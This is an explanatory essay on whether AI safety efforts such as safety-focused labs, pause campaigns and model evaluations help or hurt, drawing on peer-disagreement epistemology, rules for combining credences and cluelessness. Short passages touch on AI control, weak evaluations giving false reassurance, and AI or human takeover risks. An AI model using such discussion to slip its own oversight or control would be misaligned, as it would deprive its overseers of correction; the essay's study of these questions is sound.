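# What lasting disagreement among AI strategists shows about whether their efforts help or hurt

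## What it means to be unsure whether an effort helps or hurts

Many people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe have spent years trying to prevent it. Some founded AI companies that promise to be careful, some campaign for a halt, and some test models for dangerous abilities. They disagree about whether these efforts help. An informed strategist (someone who has worked for years on how to make advanced AI go well and knows the main arguments on both sides) may think that a colleague's work makes catastrophe more likely. The *sign* of an effort is positive if its overall effect is good compared with what would have happened without it, and negative if its overall effect is bad. *Sign uncertainty* means not knowing whether an effort's sign is positive or negative.

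In October 2025, two such people put numbers on this uncertainty in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky cofounded the funder Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether someone on a well-defined safety project could be 60% confident of doing good, or whether the odds were more like 51/49. Wiblin leaned toward 60/40 for work on security or on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). Karnofsky thought even 51/49 was too generous. He said that the more people learn of considerations they had missed, the closer the figure will get to just over 50%.

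Wiblin and Karnofsky were mostly answering different questions. Wiblin's 60/40 was about how the work will look in 20, 30 or 50 years. Karnofsky was counting effects over billions of years on every being that will ever exist, and he said that by that measure even giving out malaria nets comes very close to 50/50. Wiblin agreed that 51/49 sounds more realistic over billions of years, and Karnofsky agreed that 60/40 becomes more reasonable as the scope shrinks. So time span and scope account for most of the gap, though probably not all of it, because several of the harms Karnofsky worried about would occur within a decade. For example, a technique for controlling AI could help a small group of humans seize power, or a safety researcher could annoy the wrong official.

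It is also unclear what the 60/40 split covers. Wiblin's question set a 60% chance of a positive effect against a 40% chance of a neutral or harmful one, but a few minutes later he said that almost all of this work would, overwhelmingly likely, make no difference. These statements conflict if the split covers all projects, so it makes most sense to apply it only to projects that make a difference. If 95% of projects change nothing, a 60/40 split of the rest means that 3% help and 2% harm. Both men were also talking about one person choosing one project. Karnofsky allowed that doubling all safety work at once would probably have better odds than 51/49.

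### Three efforts, and how they could backfire

A *safety-focused lab* is a company that builds frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and says it exists partly to reduce AI risk. Anthropic is the usual example. Such a lab could help by developing safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy, but it could also do harm by adding strong competition that pushes those rivals to develop AI faster.

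A *pause campaign* is organised pressure to halt or limit the development of more capable AI. A halt would give safety research time to catch up. The philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed by Wiblin, would prefer a moratorium, which lasts until society decides to end it. But a campaign can also turn people against the whole cause and leave the next proposal with less support.

*Evaluation work* means testing AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, inside or outside the company that built them. A good test can reveal a danger in time to act on it, but a weak one can reassure people who ought to stay worried. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that Anthropic's model had become too capable for most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the company based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff. This example shows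 both a weakness in the tests and a benefit of having an outsider check them.

These are only a few of the ways to do harm. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, posted a longer collection to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many people in the field use. The main routes are these:

- Bad regulation can leave things worse than before, and some policies could raise the risk of conflict between great powers.
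- Centralising power over AI makes authoritarian rule more likely. Spreading it out makes misuse more likely.
- Activism can polarise people against the cause.
- Work that prevents a takeover by AI may raise the relative chance of a takeover by humans, which might be worse.
- Attempts to control AI systems could make adversaries of them. If the systems are moral patients, beings whose welfare counts for its own sake, control could also wrong them.
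- Misleading or useless work can create a false sense of security.
- As the field grows and goes mainstream, it may lose some of its integrity.
- Safety work can speed up AI itself, through its techniques or through the talent, money and attention it attracts. Schmied points out that AI safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

A list like this has no probabilities in it, and an equally long list of unexpected benefits would be easy to write, so its length is poor evidence about whether an effort helps or hurts. The entry on centralising power is the most awkward, since nearly every policy makes power either more or less centralised, and both can do harm. Karnofsky concluded from this that anything touching policy has a chance of doing harm that approaches 50%. That seems too quick, because the two risks may not be equal, and someone with good reason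 to think one is much larger has good reason to push against it. Schmied gives "maybe 60%" that the field has been net positive so far, but warns that this figure is not at all firm.

### Four things that go by the same name

Two people can both say they are unsure of an effort's sign and be in quite different positions.

Someone who is unsure whether an effort helps or hurts may assign a probability close to one half. Karnofsky has considered the question, and his probability is slightly above 50%. He can act on it much as a gambler bets on a coin with a very slight known bias.

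Another strategist may think that no single probability is justified. DiGiovanni, in the compilation *Quotes*, doubts that anyone can weigh the backfire effects against the benefits precisely enough to call an intervention positive or negative in expectation without making an arbitrary choice. On this view, a 51% chance that an effort helps is a more precise estimate than anyone can justify. Suppose the evidence allows any probability of helping from 40% to 65%, and that the benefit and the harm would each come to 100 units. The expected result then lies anywhere between −20 and +30, and the evidence favours neither end. Philosophers call the more general predicament cluelessness. It is like not knowing the chance of heads for a bent coin that nobody has tossed, which differs from knowing that a fair coin has an even chance.

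Some efforts help or hurt depending on circumstances. Wei Dai (2025) gives a clear example in *Legible vs. illegible AI safety problems*. Some safety problems are legible, meaning that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand them. Dai assumes that leaders are unlikely to release a system while such a problem remains open, so solving it brings the release forward. If other problems remain that leaders cannot see, researchers then have less time to solve those, and even good research on the legible problem makes things worse. Research on a problem can therefore go from helping to hurting once the problem becomes legible.

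Several commenters rejected the assumption about leaders. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had its "MechaHitler" episode, which hardly looks like waiting for visible problems to be solved. If companies release their systems regardless, solving a visible problem loses no time and the research is good. The leaders' behaviour is thus a *crux*, meaning that someone who changed their mind about it would also change their conclusion. Someone might think the research is 90% likely to help if leaders release regardless and 10% likely to help if they wait, and find the two equally probable. That person would also report 50%, but unlike Karnofsky's 50%, theirs would change a lot if they learned one fact about how companies behave.

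Whether an effort helps or hurts can also depend on the size of the competing risks. In November 2025, Wiblin told the policy researcher Helen Toner, in a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, that similarly informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Someone who puts it at 50% may accept a policy that dangerously concentrates power if it prevents that catastrophe, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would think the same policy creates far more risk than it removes.

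Finally, whether an effort helps or hurts may depend on values. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long humanity should wait before building AI far beyond human ability, and judges only by the interests of people who already exist. Most of them will die of ordinary causes if nothing changes. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. According to a note on the forum version, the paper sets aside the impersonal view, which aims to minimise existential risk, and doesn't cover everything needed for an all-things-considered verdict on timing. Two people could therefore agree on every consequence of a ten-year pause, including the number of deaths, and still disagree about whether the campaign that won it did good.

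This explanation is easy to overuse. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström (2026) calls the case for acceleration abhorrent "given the present circumstances" and worries about dying in an AI apocalypse before the age of 65. That worry is about the interests of an existing person, which Bostrom counts, so at least part of their disagreement must be about how likely the apocalypse is.

### Why the odds do not settle the matter

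Even a well-founded probability of helping leaves open whether an effort is worth making, because the harm may be larger than the help. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 45% chance of doing 150 units of harm. Its *expected value*, the average result weighted by probability, is

0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 150 = 55 − 67.5 = −12.5.

A project that will probably help can still do harm on average if the possible loss is large enough. If *p* is the chance of helping, *G* the average gain when it helps and *L* the average loss when it hurts, the expected value is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is positive only when *L*/*G* is smaller than *p*/(1 − *p*). With a 60% chance of helping, the average loss must be less than one and a half times the average gain. With a 51% chance, the loss can exceed the gain by only about 4%.

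Karnofsky encouraged listeners to join the field by saying that 51/49 odds are still 51/49 on perhaps the most important event in human history. High stakes make a small edge more valuable, but they multiply the losses as well as the gains. If the harms are 5% larger than the benefits, a 51/49 project has a negative expected value, and higher stakes make that value more negative. Neither Karnofsky nor Wiblin said how large the harms would be compared with the benefits, so two people could agree on either man's odds and still disagree about whether to take the job.

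*Counterproductive altruism* argues that a class of interventions can do net harm even if almost every example does good. For instance, ninety-nine projects worth +1 each and one worth −150 add up to −51. Evaluation work or safety-focused labs could therefore do net harm even if their defenders are right about every success they cite.

### When someone equally good gets a different answer

Philosophers usually approach disagreement through much smaller cases. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five people at a restaurant who agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill evenly. Two of them do the sum in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each share is $43, and the other becomes just as confident that it is $45. They have done this many times before, and when their answers differed each was right as often as the other. Neither has drunk more wine tonight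 or is more tired. Christensen thinks that each should now treat the two answers as about equally likely. (They should not settle on $44. What they split is their confidence, not the bill.)

The two diners are *epistemic peers* on the question of the bill, meaning that each was about as likely as the other to be right, judged before they learned that they disagreed. If the judgement could come afterwards, anyone could deny that an opponent was a peer just because the opponent had given the wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists factors in this judgement, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and bias, and adds that peers can differ on individual factors as long as the differences cancel out.

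Christensen also has a case closer to AI strategy. Two weather forecasters have the same data, the same training and equally good records, but one puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Although applying their models takes judgement as well as arithmetic, he still thinks each should move toward the other's estimate. How far such a rule applies to groups of people and to messier questions is a separate, long argument.

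The diners can add up the bill on a phone, and the forecasters will know by tomorrow evening whether it rained, but AI strategists have no such check. Nobody will ever observe the world in which Anthropic was not founded, so nobody has a record of being right about what its founding did. Strategists have to judge one another by years of work, familiarity with the arguments and success on other questions. Even without a track record, they may have to count one another as peers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this situation to guessing which of two people is heavier. The two almost certainly do not weigh exactly the same, but someone who cannot tell which is heavier has to plan as if they did.

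In February 2026 the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked attendees of a summit on existential risk how likely humanity is to go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave probabilities from 5% to 95%. They also disagreed about whether the field should spend more or less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected human-level AI sooner tended to favour spending more. Commenters objected that the organisers had drawn their guests largely from one cluster of opinion. If so, the full range of informed views may be even wider.

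In the restaurant case, the only likely explanation for the two answers is that somebody made an arithmetic mistake. A lasting split among informed strategists could have several explanations. The effort's benefits and harms may nearly cancel. The evidence may be too thin to support any particular number. Or the strategists may have taken their views from the same few friends and employers, or may want different things from the future. When informed people remain divided about an effort after years of hearing each other out, how much does the division show about the effort, how much about the evidence, and how much about the people?

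## The view that a split should move estimates toward even odds

One answer is that the division should change what each strategist thinks of the effort. Suppose two informed strategists have studied the same safety-focused lab for years. One gives it an 80% chance of being helpful overall and the other gives it 30%. On the *equal weight view*, a peer's opinion should count as much as your own, so neither of them can stay put. The first should become less confident that the lab helps and the second more confident, and because they started on opposite sides of 50%, both finish closer to it. (Strategists at 80% and 60% disagree too, but nothing in the view would send both of them toward even odds.)

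The view's best-known defenders are the philosophers Adam Elga, David Christensen and Richard Feldman. Their case rests on the premise that peers who disagree are in symmetrical positions, and on a rule about which reasons may break the symmetry.

### Symmetry between peers

Christensen compares two peers to two watches of the same make and age that have both kept good time. His own reads 4:10 and his friend's reads 4:20. He has some reason to think his friend's watch is fast, but just as much reason to think his own is slow, and it makes no difference that his own is the one he is wearing.

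An opinion may seem different from a watch, because a strategist finds her own reasons convincing and her colleague's unconvincing. Christensen replies that, before either had thought about the lab, both would have agreed that if they came to disagree, each was equally likely to be wrong. Each also knew that her own reasoning would then look convincing to her, so she learns nothing new when it does.

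Strategists often have evidence that they cannot share. Someone who works at a lab may have seen its leaders make a hard decision well, while someone who left may have seen them make one badly. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen thought that a person could keep a disputed belief on the basis of an insight he could not communicate. Feldman responded with an example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of two people with equally good eyesight looking out a window. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of the quad, and the other sees nobody there. Neither can share the experience, but both should clearly become less sure. Private evidence justifies someone in favoring her own view only if she has a reason, beyond the fact that the evidence is hers, to think it is better than the other person's.

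A strategist could also defend keeping her estimate by saying that both sides may be perfectly reasonable, since sensible people can weigh the same considerations differently. Christensen tests this idea with two doctors treating a very sick patient. The first puts 65% on diagnosis A and 35% on B, because A is simpler. The second reverses the figures, because B fits the data better. Diagnosis A calls for an excruciating treatment. If the first doctor admits that his colleague's figures are as well supported as his own, he has no good answer when the patient asks why he is ordering the painful option. This kind of tolerance lets him act as though the other opinion did not exist, even though it feels open-minded. A strategist has the same problem when she asks other people to bear the burdens of a policy because of her own 80% estimate.

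### The independence principle

The *independence principle* governs what can break the symmetry. It requires you to set aside the reasoning behind your own opinion on a question when you judge how far to trust someone else's. Croce's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* credits the standard wording to Christensen. Under this principle, the strategist at 80% can't conclude that her colleague is a poor judge of labs just because she thinks the lab is helpful and he disagrees.

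Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, shows what happens without such a rule. Two friends watch a long series of horse races without ever learning the results. At the start, each thinks the other is an equally good judge. Suppose one of them is allowed to be 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she will expect to have been right in about 70, so she will be almost certain that she is the better judge, though she has only compared her verdicts with her friend's. Elga finds this just as absurd if she really was the better judge, because the comparison gave her no evidence of it.

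AI strategists never see which side of a dispute was right, so one who assumes she was right every time could conclude that she is the best judge in the field without having checked any of the answers.

The principle still leaves plenty of grounds for discounting an opponent. In another version of Christensen's restaurant case, the friend says that each diner owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen may dismiss that answer, because checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and his friend has evidently not done it. Disputes over whether a lab does good have no check that reliable, so bias is a more useful ground. Christensen's example is a parent who is sure that her child is the best violinist in the school. An employee who thinks well of her own lab is in a somewhat similar position, but so is a campaigner who has opposed the lab for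 five years and lost several friends over it.

### How far each should move

Elga argues that when you find that someone disagrees with you, you should set aside your reasoning on the question and what you know of theirs, and consider what probability you would have given to being right if such a disagreement arose. That should now be your probability that you are right. You may take into account the circumstances, such as the other person being tired. The probability is 50% if the other person is your peer and the circumstances are ordinary, lower if they are a better judge than you, and higher if they are a worse one.

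Christensen uses the example of the doctors to argue for the same conclusion. If the first doctor knows from long experience that his colleague is slightly more reliable than he is, he should treat the patient for B, her diagnosis, which means giving her opinion more than half the weight. If the opinion of someone slightly more reliable deserves slightly more than half the weight, then the opinion of someone equally reliable deserves half.

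Feldman's version of the view concerns belief rather than degrees of confidence. As Ferrari and Pedersen explain in *Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, it requires both peers to suspend belief when one believes a claim and the other disbelieves it. So if one strategist thinks the lab helps and another thinks it hurts, both should give up those beliefs. But suspending belief does not necessarily mean being 50% sure, so a further argument is needed to conclude that the odds are even.

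### Two ways to combine 80% and 30%

Most writers have taken equal weight to mean averaging, which puts both strategists at 55%. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, think this is a mistake. They argue that a rule gives two people equal weight as long as it returns the same answer when the two swap opinions, and that other rules besides averaging do this. They prefer to multiply odds.

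Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The first strategist's 80% is odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The second's 30% is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The product is about 1.71, which converts back to a probability of 1.71/2.71, or 63%. In terms of the original probabilities *p* and *q*, the rule is

*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)) = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63.

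The answer is higher than the average because 80% is a stronger opinion than 30%. An 80% estimate means odds of 4 to 1 that the lab helps, while a 30% estimate means odds of only 2.3 to 1 that it doesn't.

| The two opinions | Averaging | Multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 30% | 55% | 63% |
| 80% and 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% and 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 70% and 70% | 70% | 84% |

The rules differ most in the last row. Multiplying can produce a figure higher than either person started with. Easwaran and colleagues defend this with a case of Christensen's, in which a doctor is 97% sure of a drug dose and asks an equally qualified colleague to work it out separately. The colleague is 96% sure of the same dose. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence, although the colleague has confirmed the answer. Multiplying raises it above 99.8%, because the two doctors are very unlikely to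 make the same mistake.

The result of averaging also depends on the order of the conversations. If the strategist at 80% talks first to the colleague at 30% and then to a third strategist at 50%, she moves to 55% and then to 52.5%. If she meets them in the opposite order, she moves to 65% and then to 47.5%, which is below even odds. If she multiplies odds instead, she reaches 63% in either order, since someone at 50% doesn't change her odds.

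Multiplying the odds is appropriate when each person brings separate evidence. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes the rule as in effect adding the other person's evidence to your own, at least for opinions about objective chances. The rule also assumes that each opinion is exactly as informative as its odds imply, so a colleague must be four times as likely to arrive at 80% if the lab helps as if it does not. When two people share some of their evidence, multiplying counts the shared part twice.

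If two strategists have read the same documents and heard the same arguments, the open question is whose reading of them is correct. Easwaran and colleagues handle a similar case, Christensen's two weather forecasters, by applying their rule to the competing readings of the data instead of to the chance of rain. When two people are equally confident in opposing readings, the readings cancel out, which for the two strategists gives 55%, the same as averaging. But the rule differs from averaging when two forecasters both reach 55% from the same data. Each should then go up a little, to 58% in the paper's example, because each has confirmed the other's reading.

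Informed strategists already know the main arguments on both sides, so they share most of the evidence and 55% is the better guide. Any private evidence each has moves the figure somewhat toward 63%.

The strategists' starting estimates matter more than the choice of rule. The figure of 63% assumes a sensible starting estimate of 50%, before anyone looked into this lab. Suppose that both strategists instead started at 70%, perhaps because they think that most careful companies do some good. The one at 80% then found only a little evidence in the lab's favour, while the one at 30% found a lot against it. Easwaran and colleagues correct for a shared starting point by dividing the combined odds by the starting odds once. Dividing 1.71 by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, gives odds of about 0.73, which is a probability of 42%. With a shared starting point of 30%, the same two opinions combine to 80%,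 because the second strategist's 30% then adds nothing. The same opinions can therefore favour the lab or count against it, depending on a starting estimate that neither strategist has given.

### What a divided group shows

The starting estimate matters even more when a whole group votes. The simplest model goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his theorem about juries in 1785. Each judge says whether the lab helps or hurts. Each has the same chance *r* of being right, whichever answer is true, and the judges make their mistakes independently of one another. If *m* of them say that it helps and *n* say that it hurts, the rule for updating is

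new odds = old odds × (*r* / (1 − *r*))^(*m* − *n*).

If ten judges are each right 60% of the time, each vote multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A 6 to 4 split in the lab's favour is a margin of two votes, which multiplies the odds by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Someone who began at even odds should move to 2.25/3.25, or 69%.

Easwaran and colleagues point out that a unanimous vote of ten is exactly as strong as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000, because only the margin counts. Most people find that hard to believe, with some reason. The formula treats each judge's reliability as known, but in practice so close a vote would make anyone wonder whether the judges were reliable.

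If the ten judges split 5 to 5, the margin is zero and the odds do not change. Someone who began by thinking the lab was 50% likely to help stays at 50%, and someone who began at 80% or 20% stays there too. People who conclude from the split that the chances must be about 50/50 are relying on their own assumption, because the split gives no reason to move toward 50%.

This result looks as though it lets the strategist at 80% off the hook. If the votes of ten colleagues cancel out, she might think that she can keep her figure. But her 80% is partly the product of her own judgement, and the split bears on how good that judgement is. The chance of a 5 to 5 split depends heavily on how reliable the judges are:

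| Chance that each judge is right | Chance that ten split 5 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 55% | 0.23 |
| 60% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.0015 |

Ten judges who are each right 90% of the time would split evenly on about one question in 670. Ten who are each right 55% of the time would do so on nearly one in four, about 157 times as often. Suppose someone was 90% sure that strategists were right 90% of the time on this kind of question, and thought there was a 10% chance that they were right only 55% of the time. After seeing ten of them split evenly, she should be only about 5% sure that they are right 90% of the time. Philosophers call such a split *higher-order evidence* because it is evidence about how reliable your reasoning is, rather than about the lab.

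An even split among ten judges hardly shows whether they are right 50%, 55% or 60% of the time, because the figures for the three are so close. The difference matters, since judges who are right 60% of the time are worth listening to in large numbers. A larger group would make these accuracies easier to tell apart. A hundred independent judges would split exactly in half about 5% of the time if each were right 55% of the time, but only about 1% of the time if each were right 60% of the time. With a group of either size, the inference depends on the judges having reached their opinions separately.

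The strategist at 80% can now work out how much her own reading of the lab should move her. If people like her are right about labs 55% of the time, her reading multiplies her starting odds by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2. That takes her to 55% if she started at even odds, and to 74% if she started at 70%. In both cases she falls most of the way back to her estimate from before she studied the lab. So the split pulls confident people toward their starting estimates, and toward even odds only if they started there.

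Christensen comes to a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He observes that disagreement "flourishes when epistemic conditions are bad", either because the evidence is thin or badly distributed, or because emotion and intellectual limits keep people from handling it well. Peers disagree little in large parts of mathematics and science but a great deal in politics, religion and philosophy, his own subject. He accepts that people in such fields should hold their opinions with less confidence. He also sees a possible drawback, since a field may learn faster when different people believe too strongly in different ideas and work hard to defend them. Even if their overconfidence helps the field, he does not think that makes it any more rational.

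### Objections

Elga worried that the equal weight view would leave thoughtful people with no opinion on anything controversial. He replied that peers are rare in such disputes. In his example, Ann and Beth, two intelligent friends at opposite ends of politics, disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether humans have souls and what part rights play in ethics. Even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about these related questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Beth is therefore not her peer on this subject, and Ann need not give Beth's opinion equal weight. A lab's defender and its critic can reason in the same way, because they probably also disagree about how soon dangerous systems will arrive and whether competitors will copy safety measures. If that is enough to disqualify an opponent as a peer, the equal weight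 view offers little guidance on the disputes where people most want it.

Ann could try setting aside the whole cluster of questions at once. Elga thinks this would leave too little of her outlook for her to have a definite opinion of Beth's judgement, so the view would not imply anything about whether she should change her estimate. But he adds that two people who share most of their outlook, and differ only on one issue and a few close to it, may well be peers about that issue, in which case each should move toward the other's estimate. Most AI strategists seem closer to this pair than to Ann and Beth, since they share the fear of catastrophe and know each other's arguments.

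The person who disagrees with you doesn't have to be exactly as reliable as you are, either. Christensen notes that if a slightly less accurate calculator gets a different total, you should still become less sure of yours. Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, adds that it is hard to find a good judge of who counts as a peer, and in these disputes the people who judge whether an opponent qualifies are the ones who would have to change their minds if he did.

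A second objection applies the view to itself. Weatherson notes that the equal weight view is a philosophical position that able philosophers reject, so its defenders should give weight to those opponents and become less confident in it. In *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010), Elga conceded that a view with no exceptions gives incoherent advice when people disagree about how to respond to disagreement. He instead defended a view that recommends giving ground on many matters but not on that question. The exception looks convenient, and Lamb (2013), in *Saving the Equal Weight View from Itself*, judged the replies available at the time, including Elga's, less than satisfying. Christensen accepted the consequence, telling 3:16 AM, an online philosophy magazine, that he is less confident than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists agreed with him, though he suspects he is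 still a bit more confident than his view allows.

This objection shows that nobody should be certain of the equal weight view, but not that the view is false. Suppose the strategist at 80% thinks it equally likely that she should move to 55% and that she may stay where she is. A rough compromise puts her at 67.5%, so even someone who only half believes the view has to move 12.5 points. *More Hope for Conciliationism* argues that some view of this kind probably follows if evidence about your own reliability should affect your beliefs at all. A strategist has good reason to accept that condition, because without it she could learn that people like her are usually wrong about labs and carry on exactly as before.

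People in a dispute tend to find one objection to this view most persuasive, which is that it ignores how good the arguments are. One strategist may have reasoned well and the other badly, and it seems perverse to make the first give up a sound conclusion because of the second's mistake. The philosopher Thomas Kelly made this objection and later developed an alternative that counts the arguments as well as the opinions.

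Christensen's reply starts with a diner who calculates that each share of the bill is $43, while 17 companions, all expert calculators, agree on $45. If only the quality of his arithmetic mattered, he could stay fully confident whenever he happened to be right. Nearly everyone would call that irrational. Christensen then imagines a doctor who has just worked out a dose and learns that someone earlier gave her a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. She may be in the other 1%, with a correct dose, but she must still have it checked before she gives it to the patient because she cannot tell on her own which group she is in.

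Strategists who hold this view can still weigh arguments. The 80% and 30% estimates already reflect how each strategist judged the arguments, and a new one can change both. They still have to decide how much the disagreement itself should count after they have heard each other out. The strategist at 80% may be right that her arguments are better. But she is relying on the same judgement that the split has given her reason to doubt, and her colleague at 30% is just as sure of his own judgement.

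## The view that a split shows no single probability is justified

Suppose one strategist puts a lab's chance of helping at 80% and another puts it at 30%. Their combined estimate can be as low as 42% or as high as 80%, depending on the rule for combining their opinions and on where both started. Someone who can't defend one rule and one starting point over the others can't really defend the resulting number. Some philosophers conclude that a person in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of looking for a single number.

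### A range instead of a number

An *imprecise probability* is a range of probabilities, held when the evidence does not single out one number. In the usual formal version, a person's opinion is a set of probability functions, each of which gives every possibility a precise probability. As Greaves (2016) explains in *Cluelessness*, the idea is that when the evidence does not clearly favour one function over certain others, a rational person stays neutral and keeps them all.

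Suppose a lab will do 100 units of good if it helps and 100 units of harm if it hurts. A strategist gives a range of probabilities that it will help, from 30% to 80%. The lab's expected value is −40 at the bottom of that range and +60 at the top, so she can't say whether the lab is good or bad in expectation.

A strategist with a precise 50% has no preference either, because her expected value is exactly zero. But suppose the lab also gives useful software to hospitals, which adds 5 units to both payoffs, so that it now does either 105 units of good or 95 units of harm. The strategist at 50% then has an expected value of +5 and ought to support the lab. The other strategist's range is now −35 to +65, so she still has no verdict, and she would need a bonus of more than 40 units to reach one. Philosophers call this lack of response to small improvements "insensitivity to mild sweetening".

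Strong enough evidence can still support a conclusion when the starting point is a range of probabilities. If the probability that the lab helps ranges from 30% to 80%, evidence 1.2 times as likely to turn up if the lab helps as if it hurts would shift the range to 34% to 83%, which still includes 50%. Evidence more than 2.3 times as likely would raise the whole range above 50%. If the range started at 10%, the evidence would have to be more than nine times as likely.

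### Simple and complex cluelessness

*Cluelessness* means having no adequate reason to expect an action to be better than, worse than or as good as its alternative when all effects are considered. Greaves distinguishes a harmless kind from a troubling one.

Suppose someone stops to help an old lady across a road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of their day and hers, and they delay or hurry other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference almost certainly changes which child. Everything that child does, and all that follows from it, is then an effect of the help. Such effects do not fade, and they are very unlikely to cancel out exactly. If the help is worth 1 unit and sets off 10,000 further effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, those effects will typically add up to about 80 units in one direction or the other. The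 chance that helping her turns out for the best is then only about 50.4%.

Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it should not bother anyone. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but not helping her might lead to one in exactly the same way. We should give the two possibilities equal probability, so they add nothing to the expected value of helping, which is still +1. Karnofsky's remark that even malaria nets come close to 50/50 over billions of years could be true in this sense without giving anyone a reason to stop buying nets.

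In *complex cluelessness*, there are some reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be much better than the other's, different reasons to think the reverse, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is also malaria nets. The standard calculation counts the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. But saving those children also changes the size of the population for decades, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Foreign funding might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. There is no principle of reasoning that the chances are 50/50 whenever the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.

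Disputes about AI efforts look complex in this sense because the opposing arguments are not symmetrical. The case for a safety-focused lab depends on whether rivals copy its safety measures, and the case against depends on whether competition from the lab makes them hurry.

Greaves herself is tentative about how deep the problem goes. The same conditions hold when someone chooses a degree course, decides whether to have children or considers giving up caffeine, and most people make these choices without feeling paralysed. She leaves open the possibility that a rational person should settle on some probability, and that the discomfort people feel about charity has a psychological explanation.

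### From a range to no guidance

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen took the argument further in *Maximal Cluelessness*, which he circulated in 2019 and published in 2021. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Judged by direct effects, the nets do far more good. But preventing deaths now could also affect humanity's chance of survival, for instance by changing the size of the population, and that matters far more in the long run. Mogensen thinks the evidence about such effects is so thin and mixed that a reasonable person's range will include probabilities on which Make-A-Wish does better. He applies the *maximality rule*, which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the range. Neither charity has a higher expected value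 than the other on all of them, so the rule permits giving to either.

Mogensen concludes that nobody has a convincing theory of choice that takes long-run uncertainty this seriously and still supports the usual rankings of charities, but he does not recommend giving to Make-A-Wish.

In a 2019 comment on *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, a forum post about the paper, Halstead objected that similar arguments seem to apply to self-interest, yet Halstead was not going to walk blindly into the road outside a hotel. A defender of ranges can agree, because although someone may be vague about the exact chance of being run over, walking out blindly is worse on every probability in the range. The argument matters only where an option is better at one end of the range and worse at the other, so how often it matters depends heavily on how wide the ranges are.

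### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a forum post that shares its main title with Greaves's paper, argues that for impartial altruists they are always too wide. The argument has three premises:

- The normative premise says that to prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, you need to expect, in some sense, that an idealised version of yourself would give A the higher expected value after adding up all the possible consequences. It is not enough that A looks good as a rule of thumb.
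- The conceptual premise says that if your understanding of those consequences is coarse enough, you have no argument for expecting your idealised self to rate A above B, below B or level with it. The two are then incomparable.
- The empirical premise says that, because of unawareness, our understanding of any two actions is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. Other grounds remain, such as honesty and compassion, which DiGiovanni mentions.

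*Unawareness* means not having thought of some of an action's possible consequences, or having thought of them only vaguely. Many people have thought of "misaligned AIs take over", for example, but the phrase covers an enormous number of futures, some far worse than others, and nobody can picture them well enough to judge how good or bad they are overall. Unlike a gambler, who knows how the dice can land, a strategist doesn't have a proper list of what could happen, let alone the odds.

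The obvious reply is that unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out, as they did for the old lady. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one new consequence should change what you expect of the undiscovered ones, so they no longer cancel out. This doesn't show that it was wrong to treat them as balanced beforehand. An urn might hold coins in which every one biased towards heads has a partner equally biased towards tails. Before anyone tosses a coin from this urn, the probability of heads should be exactly 50%, even though the first toss will change that figure. A participant in a question-and-answer thread put a very similar case to DiGiovanni, and he accepted the 50% (Tremlett and DiGiovanni 2026, *AMA*). But he maintained that there are general reasons to expect unknown consequences to be lopsided, one being that people tend to notice the hypotheses they find interesting. He does not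 claim to know the direction of this bias, however, which makes it rather like a coin from the urn.

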